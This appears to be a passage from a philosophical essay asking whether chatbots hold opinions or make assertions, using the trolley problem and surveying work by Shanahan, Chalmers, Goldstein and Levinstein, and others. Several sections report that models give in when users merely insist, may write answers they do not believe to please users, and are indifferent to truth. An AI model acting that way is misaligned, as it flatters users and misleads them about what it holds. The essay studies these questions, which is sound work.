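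Stone and Stojnić don't conclude that a chatbot means what it writes. If "I think" has its ordinary meaning, it attributes a thought to the speaker. Their account therefore implies that if the chatbot has no thoughts, its whole sentence about the lever is literally false, even if the user should pull the lever. They take a similar view of ChatGPT calling one of Guinzburg's essays "stunning", since they doubt that ChatGPT makes aesthetic judgements at all. In conversation, however, "I think" often just softens what follows. A reader who takes it that way can ignore it and ask whether pulling the lever is right.

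### Whether the chatbot cares about the answer

Shanahan is cautious about the word "believes" because he distinguishes the bare model from the system around it. The bare model may give "pull" a high probability after "I think you should", but that isn't the same as thinking that someone should pull a lever. He compares this to predicting that "little" will follow "Twinkle, twinkle", which a model can do even though there is no such thing as knowing "that twinkle twinkle little".

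The whole chatbot is a better candidate for having beliefs, but Shanahan thought that simple question-answering systems could not test their sentences against the world. He did not object to people casually saying that a chatbot believes something, as they might say that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance, which means treating something as a rational agent to interpret its behaviour.

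Like Millière and Buckner, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) object in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a training goal doesn't fully describe what a system does. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, yet people also track the truth about many things. A model may likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. Shanahan could reply that belief also requires some way of checking and correcting what one says. A chatbot with a search tool can check and correct some of its factual claims, but nobody can look up the answer to a moral question such as whether to pull the lever.

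People check moral views mostly by thinking them through and arguing with each other. Shanahan includes both among the ways people test what they say, and a chatbot can at least take part in an argument. It then matters whether the chatbot changes its advice because of a reason or because the user insists. Experiments on user pressure have found that models often give in when the user insists without giving a reason.

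Hicks, Humphries and Slater make a different criticism in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They use the word in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least "soft" bullshit, which requires only this indifference. "Hard" bullshit also involves trying to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, so it is harder to attribute to a system that may have no intentions. On their account, the chatbot recommends pulling the lever because the sentence resembles what an adviser would write.

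The same objection applies here. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) points out that a model with some understanding of physics would better predict the words in a physics textbook. But the criticism is harder to dismiss for moral advice. Raters can check an answer about physics, but they can't check one about the trolley problem and may reward the reply they like. Himmelreich also found that GPT-4o's advice about the lever depended heavily on the wording, which fits the charge of indifference.

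Even so, a bullshitter can have opinions. A salesman who tells every customer that the blue car is the best may happen to prefer it himself. His indifference to the truth makes his words poor evidence of what he thinks, but it doesn't show that he has no opinion. The same applies to the chatbot if its advice is bullshit.

### Representing the scene and favouring an action

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models have internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act, which together would amount to beliefs and desires. They consider the evidence for representations quite strong. In one experiment they discuss, researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without describing the rules or the board. The researchers then trained a probe, a separate program that reads the model's internal activity, to identify whether each of the 64 squares was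 black, white or empty. Its error rate was 1.7%.

A powerful probe might compute the board from the list of moves even if the model had no representation of it. Researchers can test this by editing the model's internal activity that the probe reads. If they change a square from black to white and the model's moves change to suit the new board, the model was using that information.

A language model could represent the trolley scene similarly, with five people on one track and one on the other. But someone can picture the scene accurately and still have no idea what to do. An opinion about the lever also requires something that favours pulling it, so dispositions matter.

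According to interpretationism, a view associated with Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour. A chatbot's behaviour consists mostly of writing, but Goldstein and Levinstein think a person who acted only through text could still have beliefs and desires. They also cite games in which GPT-4 divided money with another player. After proposing a division in one game, GPT-4 tended to ask for a smaller share when it later played the responder.

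Goldstein and Levinstein regard unstable answers as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. If slightly rewording a question reverses the advice, it is hard to see the advice as serving a single aim. They suggest two replies. Each session may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain the different answers, including some that the model doesn't believe.

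The second idea, that a model tries to please the user, explains why it might side with whoever tells the story. The idea is less convincing as an explanation of why GPT-4o gives opposite answers to the same prompt, because nothing in the prompt indicates that one user wants a "yes" and another a "no". And if a chatbot wrote "I think you should pull the lever" only to please a user, the user can't learn from that sentence what the chatbot thinks of the case.

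Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence on whether language models have beliefs and desires is inconclusive. Later tests of models' preferences also gave mixed results. The models' rankings of outcomes predicted the advice they gave but had little effect on how well the models worked.

### One speaker for each conversation

The philosopher David Chalmers avoids part of this dispute in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). He says a system has a "quasi-belief" when its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, whatever else real belief may require. If the chatbot recommends pulling the lever, answers objections, and gives consistent advice when the user changes the number of people on the track, it has a quasi-belief that the user should pull the lever. Attributing this quasi-belief to the chatbot helps predict what it will write next, even if nobody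 knows whether it is conscious.

The obvious objection is that too many things have quasi-beliefs, since even a thermostat behaves as if it believed the room was cold. A defender of Chalmers can accept this and reply that a chatbot's behaviour supports a much richer interpretation. But an actor playing a councillor also behaves for two hours as if he wanted the high street closed to cars. A chatbot may therefore have a quasi-opinion while only playing a part, so a reader who learns that it has one still wouldn't know whether it is role-playing.

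Chalmers also asks what has the quasi-beliefs. The model is a poor candidate because it is in huge numbers of conversations at once and may defend opposite views in them. The hardware isn't much better, since different machines may handle different messages in one conversation. He proposes that the speaker is tied to the conversation. This resembles Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each session produces a separate agent.

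Pfeffer and colleagues' results imply that two users who send GPT-4o the same question about the lever can get opposite answers. If the model is the speaker, it contradicts itself. Under the proposal, however, each conversation has its own speaker, so the two speakers simply disagree, as two doctors at the same clinic might. A speaker is inconsistent only if it changes its answer within a conversation for no good reason, for instance by dropping its advice as soon as the user asks, "Are you sure?"

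Chalmers's proposal makes the contradictions less puzzling, but it doesn't make the advice more trustworthy. If two doctors with the same training often reach opposite diagnoses from the same scan, patients have reason to doubt both. The proposal also stretches the idea of an opinion as a fairly stable attitude, because the speaker may exist for only six messages and its view may depend on which token the program randomly drew first. People also form some of their opinions by chance, but they usually keep them for longer than one conversation.

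### Four tests for a belief inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that a model's behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs, so they propose looking inside it. They want to find a representation that marks sentences as true or false and helps to determine what the model writes. They set four criteria, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

| Criterion | What it requires | Applied to the lever |
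|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probe's readings are mostly right where the model should know the answer | The verdict has no agreed answer to check against |
| Coherence | Sentences with the same meaning get the same reading, and denials get the opposite | "You should pull the lever" and "It isn't true that you should pull the lever" get opposite readings |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the representation works across subjects | A probe that works for facts about cities also works for moral claims |
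| Use | The model relies on the representation when it decides what to write | Editing the representation changes the advice |

Accuracy is a poor criterion for opinions. Herrmann and Levinstein require it because true beliefs should help to explain why a model performs well. They therefore test it on settled facts, such as the location of Paris, and exclude contested claims such as "humans have free will". Whether to pull the lever is also contested. Moral advice can also succeed by pleasing people, even if the adviser has no true moral beliefs, so its success is weak evidence of such beliefs.

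Researchers could develop a probe on settled facts and then apply it to the claim that you should pull the lever, but the probe might have learned to detect something other than what the model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that "true" and "believed by most Westerners" coincide on the kinds of facts researchers can use. Most people accept diverting the trolley, so a probe that detected popular beliefs would probably mark the claim about the lever as true. The researchers would then credit the model with an opinion when it had only represented what other people think.

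Mistakes like this have happened with simple facts. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein retested probes that had seemed to read models' beliefs with over 80% accuracy. The original data contained no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell to 40–60%.

Coherence suits opinions better because researchers can test it without knowing the right answer. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent believer shouldn't think the number is both even and odd. Similarly, a model shouldn't represent both that the user should pull the lever and that he shouldn't.

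The criterion applies to the model's internal representation, not directly to its replies. GPT-4o-mini might have a stable internal judgement even though it answered "yes" whichever action the word stood for, but its replies give no reason to think so. Coherence alone is also too weak a test, because a representation of what most people believe could be coherent.

Uniformity may be hard to achieve. Herrmann and Levinstein cite evidence that models can represent truth differently even for positive and negative statements about cities. A probe that works for geography might therefore fail on moral claims.

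Researchers could test whether a model uses its representation of "You should pull the lever" by editing its activity to represent that sentence as false and checking whether its advice changes. A change in the advice alone would show only that the representation affects what the model writes about the lever. The evidence of an opinion would be stronger if the edit also changed how the model judged someone else who had pulled the lever and what it did when it controlled a simulated switch.

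A model could meet all four criteria and still reach the opposite verdict the next day. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must be stable over time, partly because philosophers disagree about whether people's beliefs must be stable. To test whether a model has an opinion, in the sense of a fairly stable attitude, researchers would need to repeat the tests across conversations.

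### Whether anyone has asserted it

Even if a chatbot had a view about the lever, it might be unable to assert it. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, treats assertion as a way of passing on knowledge by giving one's word. He argues that in the best cases the speaker has "discursive respect" for the listener, meaning that she considers the listener's aims in the conversation and acts accordingly. If the listener wants to know what to do about the trolley, the speaker tries to get the answer right.

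Almotahari argues that this kind of respect must be mutual, since otherwise one person would be taking advantage of the other's cooperation. People don't owe current models such respect, so he concludes that the models don't have it either. On his view, they are therefore not cooperative speakers and can't make assertions.

One objection is that the speaker's attitude may not matter, since an airport announcement gives passengers the same information whether an employee or a computer makes it. Almotahari replies that if the computer's message works without cooperation, it passes on knowledge differently from a person who gives her word. The distinction is fair, but his argument still depends on the claim that people owe models no respect as conversational partners, which anyone unsure about the moral standing of models could question.

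Butlin and Viebahn, in *AI Assertion*, rely less on the speaker's attitudes. For a system to make assertions, they require that its outputs have the function of describing the world and that the people it talks to can sanction it. A base model fails the first condition because it only continues text. Further training for correct answers may give its outputs that function, but they think such models still can't be sanctioned. A friend who gives careless advice about the lever can be, because she may lose people's trust and has reason to care about losing it.

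A company may retrain a chatbot after users rate its replies badly, but changing a system isn't obviously the same as holding it to account. If Chalmers is right that the speaker is tied to a particular conversation, the retraining also comes too late, because it affects only later speakers.

Butlin and Viebahn also consider proxy assertion, in which a machine speaks for a person or a firm. A railway station's sign can announce a delay on the railway's behalf because the railway decided what it should display when a train is late. An airline's chatbot might similarly commit the airline to the refund rules it describes. Proxy assertion doesn't account for a chatbot's opinion about pulling the lever in the trolley problem, because chatbot companies generally take no position on the problem and, as Stone and Stojnić note, the engineers who design chatbots don't choose the content of each reply.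 Nobody had endorsed Grok's apology on the company's behalf either.

Williams and Bayne, in *Chatting with Bots*, find strong considerations for and against the view that chatbots make assertions. They propose an intermediate category, "proto-assertion", based on how children learn to assert. A small child can tell her father that there is a dog outside before she understands what it means to be answerable for a claim. A chatbot's reply may likewise have some features of assertion, since the chatbot can inform the user, answer questions about its advice and withdraw it.

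The comparison is helpful, but a child normally grows into a speaker whom others can hold responsible for what she says. A chatbot may never do so, and the term "proto-assertion" might then name the puzzle without solving it. Williams and Bayne could reply that the category is still useful for describing what chatbots do now, whatever they become.

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023), Mallory avoids the need for an intermediate category by arguing that a chatbot's output has no literal meaning but has one in a game of make-believe. The user treats the text as if an adviser had written it and can learn about the real world by doing so.

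Many users would probably deny that they are pretending, although people can follow the rules of a game without thinking about them. A harder problem is explaining what users could learn from a make-believe opinion. If the chatbot is reliable on geography, a user who pretends that a geographer has answered will form true beliefs about Rwanda. But a user who pretends that a moral adviser favours pulling the lever learns only what the imaginary adviser favours, unless the reply also gives reasons that the user can assess.

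### Knowing that speakers should believe what they say

People expect speakers to believe what they assert, whichever theory of assertion is right. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out how odd it is to say, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves can be true at once, since it can rain without the speaker knowing. But someone who asserts the first half presents herself as believing it, and then denies that belief in the second half. A chatbot comes close to the same paradox if it writes, "You should pull the lever, but as an AI I have no opinions."

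In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open models from three families recognised the problem. They told the models that someone called Robin had sincerely made a statement and asked whether the statement made sense. Some statements were ordinary, some were contradictions, and others had Moore's form, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Overall, the models accepted Moore's sentences less often than the ordinary statements and more often than the contradictions, as people do.

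The researchers then described a class in which students read a sentence aloud from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads, "The side gate is closed," and adds, "but I don't believe that." This is no longer absurd, because she is only reading the first part. The models' acceptance of the sentence rose by an average of 40 percentage points when they did not write out their reasoning and 53 points when they did, far more than for an ordinary sentence. The models were evidently responding to more than familiar wording.

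In another test, the models rated what Robin would say in twelve situations. Most rated her as likely to say what she believed, even against her evidence. If Robin had checked that a gate was closed but a feeling made her believe otherwise, they rated it plausible that she would say it wasn't closed. Most also ruled out her saying that the gate was closed but that she didn't believe it. Yet when the models were given this statement and asked which situation Robin was in, they often chose one in which they had ruled it out. When they reasoned in writing, this happened in 27% to 58% of such situations, depending on the model family.

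Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. The models' written reasoning supports this. When given the sentence without a context, the models rejected it in 70% of the reasoning texts by citing a rule about assertion or naming Moore's paradox. The texts never show them working out what Robin could assert from her evidence and beliefs. But models' written reasoning doesn't always reflect how they reach an answer, and the researchers treat it only as additional behaviour.

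The experiment shows that the models have some grasp of the norm that people should believe what they assert. All the questions were about Robin, so it doesn't show whether the models follow the norm themselves. A liar may understand the norm and still break it, and a speaker who has never heard of Moore could follow it.

To test whether a chatbot follows the norm, researchers would need evidence of its beliefs other than its assertions. They could look for a representation that met Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria and read it when the chatbot wrote, "I think you should pull the lever." If the representation marked the advice as false, the chatbot would be breaking the norm. If they found no such representation, they would have little basis for calling the chatbot sincere or insincere.

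### Trusting advice that nobody believes

When a friend recommends pulling the lever, we naturally trust the advice because we trust her judgement. On Almotahari's account, a reader who trusts a chatbot in the same way relies on a speaker that can't give its word. Hicks, Humphries and Slater give another reason for caution, since a speaker that is indifferent to the truth is a bad adviser even if it has opinions. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open the possibility that the chatbot has a view, but the reader would need evidence of one before deferring to it. Chalmers would let the reader attribute a quasi-belief to the chatbot, though only for that conversation.

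On other accounts, a reader can learn from text that nobody believes. Almotahari suggests that language models might be like reliable clocks, which indicate the time without telling anyone the time as a person would. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also accept that people can learn from chatbots. In their example, a user asks whether any mammals can fly and reads that a bat is a mammal that can fly. They think the word "bat" has no meaning in the reply, but the user can still learn something true by taking it to mean the animal. Stone and Stojnić would say that he has read a true sentence, and Mallory that he has learned from a useful pretence.

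None of these explanations requires the chatbot to have a view, but the user still needs a reason to rely on the text. People trust clocks because they can check them against other clocks. They can't check a chatbot's record on the trolley problem in a similar way, so a bare recommendation to pull the lever gives the user little reason to follow it. He can learn more if the chatbot adds that five people will otherwise die, or that the person on the side track never agreed to the risk. He can weigh these points himself, and they are as good as they would be if a friend had made them.

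Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave open whether readers who mistake a chatbot's output for an assertion are still justified in relying on it. The mistake may not matter much if the reader can confirm a fact elsewhere. It matters more for advice without reasons, because readers who defer to what they take to be the adviser's view are relying on the adviser having one. In the follow-up to the ChatGPT trolley study, advice swayed readers even when it came without reasons.
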